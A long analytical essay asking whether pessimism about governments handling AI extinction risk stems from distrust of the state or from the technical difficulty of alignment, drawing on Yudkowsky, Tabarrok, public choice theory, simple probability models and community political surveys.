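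A highly competent government could cope with some of these problems. It could tax or ban a very profitable product and resist its makers' lobbying. Fear that rich companies will capture their regulators is a familiar kind of distrust, and AI mainly increases the money involved. Not knowing at what point AI becomes dangerous is a different problem, because even excellent officials can't enforce a limit that nobody can locate. They would have to stop development well before the likely danger, giving up visible benefits to avoid a disaster that might have been much further off. They would also need foreign governments to accept the same sacrifice. A competent government could negotiate such an agreement more easily, but other countries might still estimate the danger differently.

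### No agreed moment to act

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins its argument by describing an experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Five out of eight groups of three didn't report the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time. Each student was trying to look calm while checking how the others reacted.

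A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. People leave anyway because the alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for walking out. Yudkowsky thought AI would produce plenty of warning signs, but no shared signal that would let people act on them without fear of looking foolish.

Part of Yudkowsky's reason was that experts are bad at seeing a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky also expected people to explain away every success in AI. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers learned something about AI, but also that a machine could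 play chess without much general intelligence. AlphaGo's success at Go seemed more significant to him, but anyone who disagreed could still say that Go had turned out to be easier than people thought.

He once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, who had been agreeing that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One picked a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require working out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, a new result came closer to that score than people had expected but didn't reach it.

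Yudkowsky also cited a survey by Grace and colleagues of 352 researchers who had presented at two big machine learning conferences in 2015. The researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people within 121 years, but within 44 years when asked about every *task*. Yudkowsky thought respondents were saying what sounded respectable. A reader suggested, more charitably, that those asked about occupations had first estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, and then felt bound to give a later date for all occupations. On either account, the survey is a poor basis for agreeing on when to act.

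Yudkowsky was mainly addressing researchers who wanted to wait before working on alignment. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quoted his warning that people who don't act under uncertainty will, in the best case, act too late to help much. His argument applies to governments only if officials, like students in a smoky room, won't act until it is socially safe. Another reader of the essay gave a reason to doubt this assumption. People respond to alarms partly because schools have drilled them since childhood, so perhaps society could pick some semi-arbitrary advance in AI and train people to respond to it. But the reader also wondered whether this was pointless, since people should already be responding to the danger.

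The events of 2023 are at least partly evidence against the argument. MIRI reported that the public and policymakers had been more receptive to arguments about extinction than it had expected. Its chief executive attended a US Senate forum that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom, which MIRI said it would not have predicted at the start of the year. A senator could evidently discuss human extinction without fear of looking silly. But Yudkowsky had also denied that people would agree on when to act, and the guests could have answered Schumer's question and still disagreed about whether to halt anything that year.

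A highly competent government should be able to act without an alarm. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, astronomers see an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, and people start preparing at once. Such a government could likewise prepare early and write into law which test results would lead to which restrictions, so that officials wouldn't have to win the argument again when the results came in. This would answer much of the objection within one country. Rival countries would still need common knowledge that they were all going to stop, and each could use arguable evidence as an excuse to carry on a little longer.

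### Officials and engineers who each rely on the other

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give another argument for pessimism in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, they report that policymakers they meet in Washington often think AI companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry regularly tell them that regulation will fix the problem. They cite Google's chief executive, who described the risk of human extinction as pretty high but argued that a higher risk would make humanity more likely to rally against it.

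If officials and engineers each trust the other to handle a problem, both have less reason to act, and the problem may go unaddressed. This argument assumes that each group does trust the other and that this trust leads them to do less.

The evidence for the premises is mostly anecdotal and comes from campaigners describing people they have met. Some officials didn't assume that the companies had everything under control, since the UK had set up an institute in 2023 to test their models. The supplement also cites an unnamed policy adviser who said in June 2025 that Congress mostly didn't believe the companies when they said they were working on superintelligence. That suggests a different problem, because a legislator who thinks the companies are building better chatbots doesn't expect a superintelligence and so isn't relying on them to control one.

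An engineer who calls for regulation also isn't necessarily passing the problem on. If she wants a limit on all companies, she may be right that her own can't create one by itself. The chief executive's example is more worrying, because he relied on a future reaction while his company kept building the technology. His reasoning isn't absurd, since people often do take more care as a danger grows, and Barnett's forecast of stricter rules for more capable AI depends on something similar. But his reasoning is less reliable if many of the people who would have to rally are waiting for others to begin.

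If Bensinger is right that a good outcome requires solving both alignment and deployment, then engineers need governments to restrain their rivals, and governments need a technical solution from engineers. Suppose each group has a 50% chance of doing its part, independently of the other. The chance of success would be 75% if either part were enough, but it is only 25% if both are necessary. Someone who thinks the other group's work is enough will therefore be far too optimistic, even if she judges that group's abilities correctly.

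This argument is the least specific to AI of the four. A highly competent government would ask the companies for evidence that they could control their systems, hire people who could check it, and notice if it was missing. Expecting officials not to do this is mostly technocratic distrust. AI makes the checking harder, though, because a good official can consult the best experts and still not get an answer. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, both eminent AI researchers, disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and a commenter answering for MIRI under its 2024 update admitted that policymakers struggle to know which of them is making more sense.

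### Is the dispute really about alignment?

Barnett gave some support to the view that the difficulty of alignment matters more than distrust. In the discussion under his post on the social response to AI, he wrote that his disagreement with proposals for a pause often came down to how hard alignment is rather than how society would respond. Another LessWrong commenter guessed that disagreement about alignment's difficulty also mostly explained why people differed about humanity's attentiveness and competence.

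This commenter had found the new regulations of 2023 only slightly encouraging, as a sign that governments might eventually agree to halt AI development entirely. In high-risk engineering, people can normally answer most basic questions about how a system works and predict the effects of changing it. The commenter said that without such an understanding of AI, little short of a halt would be reassuring.

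The model shows how two people could see the same news so differently. Suppose a new law persuades both of them to raise the mean by one standard deviation. The chance of success rises from 16% to 50% for the person who puts the threshold at 1, but only from 0.13% to 2.3% for the one who puts it at 3. The second person may seem unwilling to give governments any credit, even though she has revised her opinion of them as much as the first.

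The commenter who answered for MIRI also said that the case for government intervention depended heavily on whether alignment would be solved in time. The commenter was comfortable assuming it would not be, and would otherwise be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". Believing the problem is hard therefore led this person to ask more of governments. If general distrust of the state were the main influence, that belief should have made the commenter keener to keep governments out.

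MIRI changed its strategy in a similar way. It had once put much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, which it thought would obviously be difficult. In 2023 it turned towards policy, partly because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and partly because public discussion had gone better than expected. One staff member disagreed, writing in MIRI's update that she expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from substantial regulatory success over the next one to three years.

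These statements are people's own accounts of their reasons, which can be wrong. The guess about competence also came from someone who believed alignment was hard, and so had an interest in treating the disagreement as technical. Barnett's admission is more persuasive because he came from the other side, but it was about whether to support a pause, not whether governments would manage one.

A person's view of how hard alignment is doesn't settle what they think of government, even if the two views often go together among people who write about AI risk. Herd wrote in *Seth Herd's Shortform* that if alignment is very hard, "we must Shut It Down or likely die", and that if it is less difficult, people should mainly work on solving it. A reader replied that someone could think catastrophe likely and still expect government involvement to make it more likely. Someone else could think the risk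 fairly low and want governments to reduce it further by ending the race between companies.

### Can a high threshold hide distrust?

A critic may suspect that "the problem is too hard for governments" is just a polite way of saying that governments are useless. This suspicion is hard to dismiss because, in the model, either belief can lead to the same forecast. For a given spread, the probability of success depends only on the distance between the threshold and the mean. Someone who puts the threshold at 2 and the mean at 0 would forecast a 2.3% chance of success. Someone who puts the threshold at 1 and the mean at −1 would make the same forecast, despite thinking the problem is easier, because they have a lower opinion of government.

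Moskovitz made a version of this objection, saying that the deployment problem was part of the societal response. It includes regulation, races between companies and pressure on their leaders, so anyone who calls it very hard has already made assumptions about how people will behave. Bensinger partly agreed. He said that two people who disagree about how readily Larry Page or Mark Zuckerberg would put the world at risk might therefore disagree about whether a careful project would have eight months or twelve to act before somebody else caused a disaster. But he maintained that his own assumptions about people were modest.

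In some arguments, reasons specific to AI are harder to separate from general views about government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed a plan for AI that gave the US government a central role. In *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), Bensinger objected that the plan required "extremely precise and correct behavior" from a giant bureaucracy, many of whose staff would inevitably have wrong beliefs about AGI and alignment. The need for precision is specific to AI, since a small mistake might be fatal. The expectation that a large bureaucracy will make mistakes is a more general view, but a fairly moderate one that many admirers of government would share.

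Soares's reasons are also more social than they first appear. He has said he doesn't think alignment is extraordinarily difficult at a purely technical level, and has compared it to other scientific fields that people have mastered. He finds the situation hopeless because almost nobody is working on the hard parts and, in his view, most people won't see the need until it is too late. He also draws on how governments behaved after COVID. For him, the threshold is high partly because he expects people to start late. A critic with more faith in public institutions could dispute that expectation without disagreeing with him about the science.

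One check is whether a pessimist's threshold moves when the facts about AI change but the facts about government don't. Yudkowsky lowered his, from something like the Second World War towards something like the First, after learning how concentrated the chip supply chain was, though nothing about officials had changed. Bensinger also says that he isn't pessimistic about society across all domains and that most technology doesn't seem dangerous to him. This is only his own description of himself, but it is what one would expect if his pessimism came mostly from the difficulty of AI. *Success without dignity*, a sketch of how the world might avoid an AI catastrophe, says that aligned AI at about human level would transform the world so much that almost any outcome would be possible. A pessimist whose threshold depends on technical difficulty should also become more hopeful about governments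 if they had such systems to help them.

Another test is how a pessimist rates other organisations at the same task. One defender of Soares explained his greater hope for companies by saying that the best governments were much further from meeting the required standard than the best companies were. That may be reasonable, since a company can do alignment research itself and a legislature can't. But a pessimist who thinks a well-run company could stop every rival on Earth from building a dangerous system, and that a well-run government couldn't, needs a separate argument about governments, because the difficulty of AI doesn't explain the difference.

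## What does distrust of government predict about AI policy?

If a pessimist relies only on her low opinion of government, and not on any argument about AI, what she should expect of AI policy depends on what she thinks is wrong with governments.

### Public choice theory

Much libertarian distrust of government draws on public choice theory, a branch of economics that assumes voters, politicians and officials pursue their own interests, just as shoppers and firms do. On this theory, policy can go badly wrong even when no one in government is stupid or wicked.

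One reason is that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups with little at stake. A rule might cost each of 300 million people two dollars a year and bring 300 firms a million dollars each. The public loses twice what the firms gain, but the firms will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, and hardly anyone will give up an afternoon to save two dollars. Economists say such a rule has concentrated benefits and diffuse costs. Hair braiding may be a real case. Many US states require hundreds of hours of training before anyone can braid hair for money. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* uses this requirement as a warning to AI regulators and attributes it to the temptation to overreact to small risks, but a public choice theorist would add that licensed braiders gain from keeping others out.

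Regulatory capture happens when the firms an agency regulates gradually get the rules they want, because they watch the agency every day and the public doesn't. This is why people were suspicious when AI executives started asking for regulation. Wheeler (2023) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling a Senate committee that the US needed a new agency to license AI projects above a certain scale. Licences usually burden a start-up more than a large company. But an executive who was sincerely worried could have made the same request, so it is weak evidence of Altman's motives.

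Politicians also focus on the short term because they face an election every few years, and they win few votes by helping foreigners or people not yet born.

A public choice theorist should therefore expect plenty of AI rules, many of them excessive or aimed at the worries of whichever groups lobbied hardest. She should also expect too little action where the people who would benefit are scattered, abroad or in the future. Only the second prediction gives her a reason to expect governments to neglect extinction risk. That reason is weaker if the danger is close, because a catastrophe ten years away would kill most of today's voters and the officials' own children.

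### Tabarrok's case against asking for help

Tabarrok applied this theory to AI and concluded that even people who are right about the danger should be wary of asking governments to deal with it. He thought governments would leave extinction risk to later generations, as they have done with public debt and climate change. He expected them to restrict private AI while racing each other to build military AI, just as they strictly regulated civilian nuclear power while building enough nuclear weapons to threaten everyone. He also doubted that any government would even consider rules against misalignment.

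Tabarrok's most interesting argument is that campaigners can win a law and still see it used against their goals. The American environmental movement of the 1970s won some of the most powerful regulations ever passed, including the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. Tabarrok says the act now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for wind and solar farms, and for highways but not for high-speed rail. In his account, organised interests reshaped the law until it obstructed the switch to clean energy. He thinks AI safety campaigners are unlikely to do better, especially as many of them want a NEPA-like permit system for AI models.

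One reader replied that a single bad law doesn't show what to expect from AI policy. The reader argued that Tabarrok would need to show that cases like NEPA are more common, or more like AI, than successes such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The reader also pointed out that other people will push for bad rules whether or not safety campaigners take part. Tabarrok answered that warnings about AI lend support to all sorts of responses, including foolish ones. He gave a good example from Altman's Senate hearing, where Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning about the survival of humanity and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

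The military argument is less convincing. A government that restricts commercial labs can still spend heavily on military AI, but so can a government that doesn't restrict them. If the armed forces depend on basic advances that companies make, slowing the companies would slow the armed forces too. Tabarrok needs to show that regulation would make the military race worse, but his nuclear example shows only that regulation failed to prevent an arms race.

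### Ignorance that advice could partly cure

The technocratic pessimist expects different mistakes. Officials who don't understand AI might set limits that are soon out of date, or trust a test that a capable model can fool. They might regulate too little because they underestimate a danger, or too much because they panic. Technocratic distrust therefore predicts poorly designed policy, but gives no particular reason to expect too little of it.

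Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, argued in a comment on Tabarrok's essay that very few people in government had understood the case for extinction risk, so nobody yet knew what they would do once they did. He thought a proper explanation might completely change their attitude, because they care about themselves and their families.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the ability to regulate it competently if that becomes necessary. This plan would suit someone who thinks officials are ignorant but can learn, but it would worry someone who thinks officials will use any added capacity to help whoever lobbies them best.

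Hiring is a partial test of the two views. In April 2024 the US commerce secretary announced that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, would take a senior post at the government's AI safety institute. One of Tabarrok's readers asked why she would want him if governments reliably put other interests ahead of safety. The appointment counts against the strongest version of Tabarrok's view. But an agency can hire an expert and still ignore him, so the appointment is better evidence that officials could find good advice than that they would follow it.

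### Inadequate Equilibria

Yudkowsky's theory of institutional failure, in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), differs from both. He thinks institutions fail because the people who could fix a problem wouldn't gain by it, because those who understand the problem can't get others to believe them, or because everyone is stuck in a bad arrangement that no one can escape by acting alone. Game theorists call an arrangement a Nash equilibrium if no one can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Some equilibria are much worse for everyone than others, and people can stay in a bad one even when they all dislike it.

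Yudkowsky's main example is babies who can't digest food and have to be fed through a vein. For decades, the only fat in the mixture American hospitals gave them came from soybean oil, and many developed liver disease. He cites a trial in which 12 of 49 babies on soybean oil died and six needed a liver transplant. Among 42 babies who switched to fish oil after their livers were damaged, three died and one needed a transplant. Omegaven, a fish-oil product, was available in Europe, but in 2016 American doctors still needed special permission to use it.

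In Yudkowsky's account, this outcome could arise without anyone wanting it, because each person was responding sensibly to what the others were doing. A doctor who used an unapproved mixture could lose her job, and a hospital that kept her on could be sued. Scientists had little reason to run a large confirming trial, because journals and universities reward discoveries more than replications. Most people had never heard of the problem, and anyone who tried to tell them had to compete for attention with people promoting other causes. A politician who took it up would have won few votes.

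The Food and Drug Administration approved Omegaven in July 2018, the year after the book appeared, but it was cautious about the evidence. FDA (2018) said that the two studies it reviewed had compared babies on Omegaven with past records of babies on soybean oil, and were not designed to show which was better. According to the drug's label, which UCSF reproduces, nobody has shown that Omegaven prevents the liver disease, or that the results are due to its balance of fatty acids, which Yudkowsky emphasised. He also wrote that in 2012 only one American hospital, in Boston, could provide a suitable mixture. But Texas Medical Center's *New drug helps reverse liver damage in preemies* (2018) reports that a Houston hospital had treated nearly 300 babies with Omegaven over the previous decade. Babies may still have died because of the delay, but the FDA's position was more reasonable than the book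 suggests.

Yudkowsky uses a good deal of public choice theory, including regulatory capture, but his main example doesn't depend on industry lobbying. He finds the same traps outside government. An early investor may turn down a founder she believes in because she expects later investors to turn him down, leaving the company without money. If markets and universities get stuck like this too, his theory gives no special reason to prefer them to the state. It also offers less hope than technocratic distrust does, because the relevant knowledge already existed. An official who hears the truth from one adviser may be unable to tell that adviser from the hundreds of others trying to influence her.

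For AI policy, the theory predicts long silences followed by sudden change. Yudkowsky suggests that American politicians avoided supporting gay marriage while journalists treated such support as a blunder, even as public opinion slowly shifted. Once some politicians supported it and got away with it, the rest quickly followed. He thought something similar happened in 2014, when Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" made it acceptable to talk about the dangers of AGI, which a careful essay by Stephen Hawking had failed to do. The burst of official interest in 2023 therefore fits this theory better than it fits a simple belief that governments never act. But the theory is hard to refute because it can explain both silence and sudden change.

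Some cases don't fit it so well. One reader pointed to the scientists who organised a large challenge to unreliable research in their spare time, before any major funder supported them. Yudkowsky had to replace an earlier example, infections from tubes placed in large veins, because hospitals had begun taking simple precautions and infections had fallen by 43%. Carl Shulman noted that the Affordable Care Act had tied federal payments to reducing these infections, which was probably part of the reason. If so, a government helped to fix a bad equilibrium by changing hospitals' incentives.

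### Why some libertarians want AI regulated

Tabarrok's distrust of government led him to oppose AI regulation, but some libertarians with a similar distrust support it. One of them explains why in a LessWrong post, agreeing that governments tend to mess up whatever they touch, but in fairly predictable ways. Regulation makes it more expensive to run a business or do research, so it often slows technology down. Libertarians usually think this is bad, but one who believes that a particular technology will kill everyone within the next decade or so may welcome it.

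The post's libertarian doesn't need to trust officials' judgement to want more time for researchers to solve alignment. She doesn't expect government tests to catch a dangerous superintelligence, or politicians to solve ethics.

The history of nuclear power gives her some support. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its rules until new power plants became uneconomical. The rules applied only in the US, but they seem to have held back research elsewhere too, and countries that still build plants use designs from before 1970. Tabarrok uses the same history to argue the other side, because the rules stopped the power plants but not the bombs. They have a real disagreement about whether regulation would slow the dangerous part of AI.

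*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* tells several invented stories in which regulation doesn't provide useful extra time. In one, an alignment researcher has spent two months checking a new model for dangerous abilities. Her manager orders her to stop and work only on getting the model past the regulator, which objects that the model has trouble recognising people with facial tattoos. In another, the US shuts down its AI labs and the research moves to India, China and elsewhere. Within four years the danger is as great as before, and the work is happening in places where people care less about safety. In a third, licensing rules outlaw open models and give the biggest companies a monopoly, which doubles their profits. The stories show how regulation might backfire, but they aren't evidence of how often it would.

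Even a rule that does slow AI may not make it safer. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists possible reasons, such as that safety research may work best just before dangerous systems arrive. A commenter on the libertarian post similarly argued that stopping semiconductor production for a year in 2003 would have delayed AI by a year, but almost nobody would have used that year to make progress on alignment. The commenter also worried that companies would keep improving their methods during a pause on large training runs, then make a sudden leap when it ended. This is a disagreement about AI research, and people's opinions of government can't settle it.

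Some libertarians think support for regulation can come from their principles as well as from fear. Nate Soares makes this case in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* (November 2023). If a factory fills a neighbour's air with lead dust, most libertarians agree that its owner should pay for the damage. Soares thinks AI companies should likewise pay for the risk they impose on everyone. Nobody would be alive to claim insurance after an extinction, so the companies would have to pay people in advance. If a company exposed eight billion people to a 1% risk of death and each of them wanted $10,000 to accept it, the bill would be $80 trillion.

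Soares doesn't think any government could run such a scheme. He wants states to enforce a worldwide shutdown of AI instead, though he says he spent years on technical research partly because he didn't expect government intervention to work. Like MIRI, he turned to governments because technical research had made too little progress, not because his opinion of them had improved.

### Can a policy that usually backfires still be worth it?

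The libertarian post's writer wants some AI regulation despite thinking that governments tend to mess things up. Even if government intervention made things worse 90% of the time, it could still be worth having, depending on how bad things already were and how much worse it made them.

Let p be the chance of survival without intervention, and q the chance of survival in the 10% of cases where intervention helps. On the harshest reading, "worse" means that nobody has any chance of surviving in the other 90%. The overall chance of survival with intervention is then 0.1q, so intervention is worthwhile only if

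0.1q > p, or q > 10p

On this reading, q has to be more than ten times p. If p is 1%, q has to be above 10%, which is possible. But intervention can't be worthwhile for anyone who puts p, the chance of survival, at 10% or higher, because q would have to be above 100%.

"Worse" might also mean something milder. If a failed intervention removes a fraction f of the original chance of survival, the condition becomes q > (1 + 9f)p. The table gives the threshold for q.

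| Survival without intervention (p) | Failure removes all of it | Failure removes half | Failure removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 50% | 27.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | Impossible | 55% | 19% |
| 50% | Impossible | Impossible | 95% |

Every row assumes that nine in ten government interventions do harm. Whether to ask for intervention still depends on p, because someone who thinks survival is very unlikely has little to lose from a harmful one. Two libertarians who agree about governments can therefore want opposite policies if one puts the chance of survival at 1% and the other at 50%.

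But the argument is weaker for people whose 1% estimate of survival may itself be wrong, because even a small doubt about how dangerous AI is can turn a reasonable gamble into a terrible one. Richard Ngo raised this under Tabarrok's essay, in a reply to Kokotajlo. He quoted the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, who advises anyone who thinks everything is doomed to avoid messing things up, since the best remaining hope is that their view of the world is mistaken. Someone who is 90% confident that the chance of survival is 1%, but allows a 10% chance that AI is much safer and survival is 90% likely, has an overall estimate of 9.9%. On the harshest reading, intervention would then have to raise survival above 99% whenever it helped.

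In the same discussion, Barnett and Kokotajlo had a more concrete version of this disagreement, about a one-year pause. Barnett said a pause would have to improve the chances of a good outcome by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. Roughly 0.7% of the world's population dies in a normal year, and he thought AI could save some of those lives if it weren't delayed. Kokotajlo accepted the figure for people who mostly care about those alive today, but thought a year's pause at about the time of AGI would improve the chances by at least ten percentage points. Barnett put the probability of catastrophe at not much above 10%, so he found it hard to see how any policy could help that much. He thought a pause might still meet the 0.7-point threshold, but was sceptical of the explanations people had given for how it would make AI safer.

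### When the rescue is worse than the danger

A footnote to the libertarian post gives an example in which regulation helps with alignment and still does more harm than good. Without regulation, AGI arrives in ten years, with a 90% chance of destroying humanity and a 10% chance of producing a utopia led by a technology executive. With regulation, AGI arrives in twenty years and the chance that somebody aligns it doubles to 20%, but an aligned AGI has a 75% chance of leading to an authoritarian dystopia. The chance of a good outcome is therefore 20% × 25%, or 5%, which is half the chance without regulation.

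Here the low opinion of government is reflected in the 75% risk of dystopia. If that risk were below 50%, regulation would be the better option. The fear is about what a powerful state would do with AI, and someone could have it while thinking officials are extremely competent, since competence would make such a state more dangerous.

The conclusion also depends on how bad the dystopia is. If the good outcome is worth 1, extinction 0 and the dystopia d, regulation is better when 0.05 + 0.15d is greater than 0.10, or when d is above one third. Someone who cares mainly about human survival might well value the dystopia that highly. Rudi C, a commenter on Tabarrok's essay, would not, having written that extinction is preferable to a stagnant totalitarian state.

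The example also assumes that aligned but unregulated AI never leads to tyranny. If half of those supposed utopias were dictatorships, the chance of a good outcome would be 5% with or without regulation. Experience of state power led Wei Dai to want more time before anyone has AGI. He has arguably lived under totalitarianism, and his parents certainly did. He replied to Rudi C that he supports a pause partly because he thinks AGI makes totalitarianism more likely.

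### Regulating a little to prevent a takeover

Some people who distrust the state and doubt that AI will kill everyone still want limited regulation. One is Dean Ball, who wrote *Before Leviathan Wakes* and, according to the Hoover Institution, was the main drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan. Ball opposes pauses, bans and almost all other AI regulation, but he makes an exception for catastrophes that people might cause by misusing AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power plants. His reasons are partly economic. If someone used an $800 billion company's model to do $5 trillion of damage, a lawsuit could never recover the full cost, so the company would have too little incentive to prevent the damage.

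Ball also fears the national security agencies will try to keep advanced AI for themselves once they realise how powerful it is. He wants to set narrow limits on the state's role before this happens, with private institutions standing between the government and the companies. The economist Tyler Cowen had made a similar argument on his blog, Marginal Revolution (2026). Cowen trusts AI companies more than any administration, but he thinks a federal government with no control over AI "will lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wants it to have some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much.

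Three months later the government ordered Anthropic to withhold its new Fable 5 model from non-US citizens, because officials believed that users had partly bypassed its safeguards. Cowen wrote in *A Dangerous Turn in AI* that Anthropic could in practice comply only by taking the model down, and that such a move could cripple AI progress. He also disclosed that he sits on the company's Economic Advisory Board. His distrust had led him to worry that officials would do too much, and he saw this order as an example.

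Distrust also affects which rules people ask for. Kokotajlo thought some detailed proposals were better than a pause and more likely to be adopted, but he could see the appeal of a pause, since companies would find a simple rule harder to corrupt. At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their most advanced internal systems can do and why they think those systems are safe. Officials would still have to enforce this requirement, but outsiders could judge the companies' explanations for themselves.

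## Are people who fear AI unusually distrustful of government?

The stereotype of the Bay Area libertarian is partly right. Libertarians are common among rationalists, but left-leaning people outnumber them in every recent survey, and most alignment researchers call themselves progressive. It is harder to tell whether members of these communities expect less of governments than other people do, because hardly any surveys have covered this.

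### Libertarians are a large minority

The largest recent survey covers readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that shares much of its audience with LessWrong. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports on 5,975 respondents. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, by the organiser of LessWrong's census, compares them with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults.

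Unusual political labels seem far more common among the blog's readers than among respondents to the General Social Survey. Among the readers, 65% chose the Democrats, 10% the Republicans and 3% independent. The other 22% included libertarians, socialists and neoreactionaries, who reject democracy. In the General Social Survey, 28% were Democrats, 26% Republicans and 44% independents, and only 3% gave another answer. The comparison is rough because the two surveys offered different options and, as the writer warned, AI wrote much of the code for the analysis.

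About 88% of the readers are also men, against 45% in the General Social Survey, and half have a graduate or professional degree, against 14%. Sex and education might both affect how people view government, so a test of whether fear of AI goes with distrust of government should compare the readers with other highly educated men.

LessWrong's census is much smaller. The table gives percentages of the people who answered its politics question.

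| Census | Answered | Libertarian | Liberal | Social democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 258 | 27.5% | 36.4% | 17.8% |
| 2023 | 493 | 25.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| 2022 | 165 | 33.9% | 27.3% | 16.4% |

Libertarians were the largest single group only in *2022 Survey Results*. Their lead would not alone be accounted for by that year's accidental write-in option, which the organiser later suspected had drawn votes away from the liberals. Only ten people used it, and if all ten had chosen "liberal" instead, libertarians would still have led by 56 to 55. Chance may explain more of the difference. In a random sample of LessWrong's readers, the margin of error on the libertarian share would have been about seven percentage points in 2022 and about four in 2023. The respondents were volunteers, so the real uncertainty is larger.

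The 2024 LessWrong census results still appear to be the latest. *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) gave plans to close the next census on 8 January 2026 and publish an analysis later that month.

The census also covers forum readers in general, a wider group than the people critics have in mind. Many of these readers aren't AI risk pessimists and don't live near Berkeley. In 2023, 83% of those who answered had never visited the community in California, and about half of all respondents lived outside the United States. In 2024, only 24% considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, and another 29% chose "sorta".

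Effective altruists are further to the left than LessWrong readers. In the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, 70% of respondents leaned left, 12% were in the centre, 7% were libertarian and 4.5% leaned right. Libertarians were nearly four times as common in that year's LessWrong census. If libertarianism were the main source of governance pessimism, effective altruists should be noticeably more hopeful about governments than LessWrong readers. This would be fairly easy to check, but the published figures on politics don't include what either group expects governments to do.

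### Alignment researchers

The best evidence about people who work on the problem is AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. In 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research itself, got answers from about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who didn't do technical alignment work. About 55% of the researchers and 80% of the effective altruists were progressive to some extent. Only four researchers and two effective altruists called themselves conservative.

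AE Studio found nearly all of these people by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. This isn't a random sample either, but it did reach people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, among other places, and 18% of the researchers said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation.

One result gives the libertarian explanation some support. The surveys asked about moral values, including how much a person values liberty. In both samples the liberty scores roughly followed a bell curve, but the researchers leaned towards liberty and the effective altruists leaned away from it. A group that cares more about liberty probably contains more people who morally object to state power, though they don't necessarily think the state is ineffective.

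AE Studio also reports that roughly two-thirds of the researchers seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. Companies could agree to slow down themselves, but most proposals for a pause need governments to enforce it. Some libertarians want governments to slow AI down, so the researchers could still be libertarians, but the result suggests that any distrust of government they have isn't usually strong enough to make them prefer leaving the companies alone.

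### Why a political label is a weak measure

A political label mostly describes what a person wants governments to do. A libertarian might expect officials to regulate everything they can, while a socialist might think the present state serves the rich and will let AI companies do as they like. The libertarian may well then give a higher probability of a strict AI law in the next five years.

Political labels don't even predict policy preferences very well. Libertarians were the largest group in the 2022 census, but respondents' average rating for taxes was 2.7 on a scale from 1 (lower) to 5 (higher), only a little below the midpoint. On a similar scale for a basic income, the average was 3.7, and at least half the respondents were in favour. Some libertarians like a basic income as a replacement for other welfare programmes, but it still gives the state a very large role.

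*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019) found that technology entrepreneurs supported liberal policies on redistribution, social issues and globalisation, but conservative policies on regulation. A survey that recorded only that an entrepreneur was a Democrat would therefore mislead readers about her attitude to a new regulator.

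Trust can also vary a lot between institutions. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 machine learning researchers about which organisations they trusted to shape AI in the public interest. The researchers had high trust in international and scientific organisations and low trust in national militaries. A single question about trust in "government" would have missed this difference by grouping the United Nations with the army.

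The 2023 LessWrong census came closer to measuring expected government performance. It asked people how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the statement "The government knows well how to balance costs and benefits." The average among 394 people was 2.0, and at least half gave a 1 or a 2. Since only a quarter of the census's respondents were libertarians, many who disagreed must have had other politics. Respondents were less negative about financial regulation, averaging 2.8 on the statement that government regulations make financial markets work well and fairly.

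These are the most useful numbers for this debate in any of the censuses. They show a low opinion of government judgement, which is not the same as governance pessimism. Barnett, for example, expected governments to regulate AI by default but doubted that the rules would weigh risks and benefits properly. He could have rated the statement about costs and benefits a 1 and still forecast regulation.

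They also lack a baseline. The user who supplied the statements had already tried such questions on a sample recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, but the published census results don't show how that sample answered. Perhaps most people disagree with such a flattering statement about government. The statement also didn't specify which government, so respondents in Finland and the United States presumably had different ones in mind.

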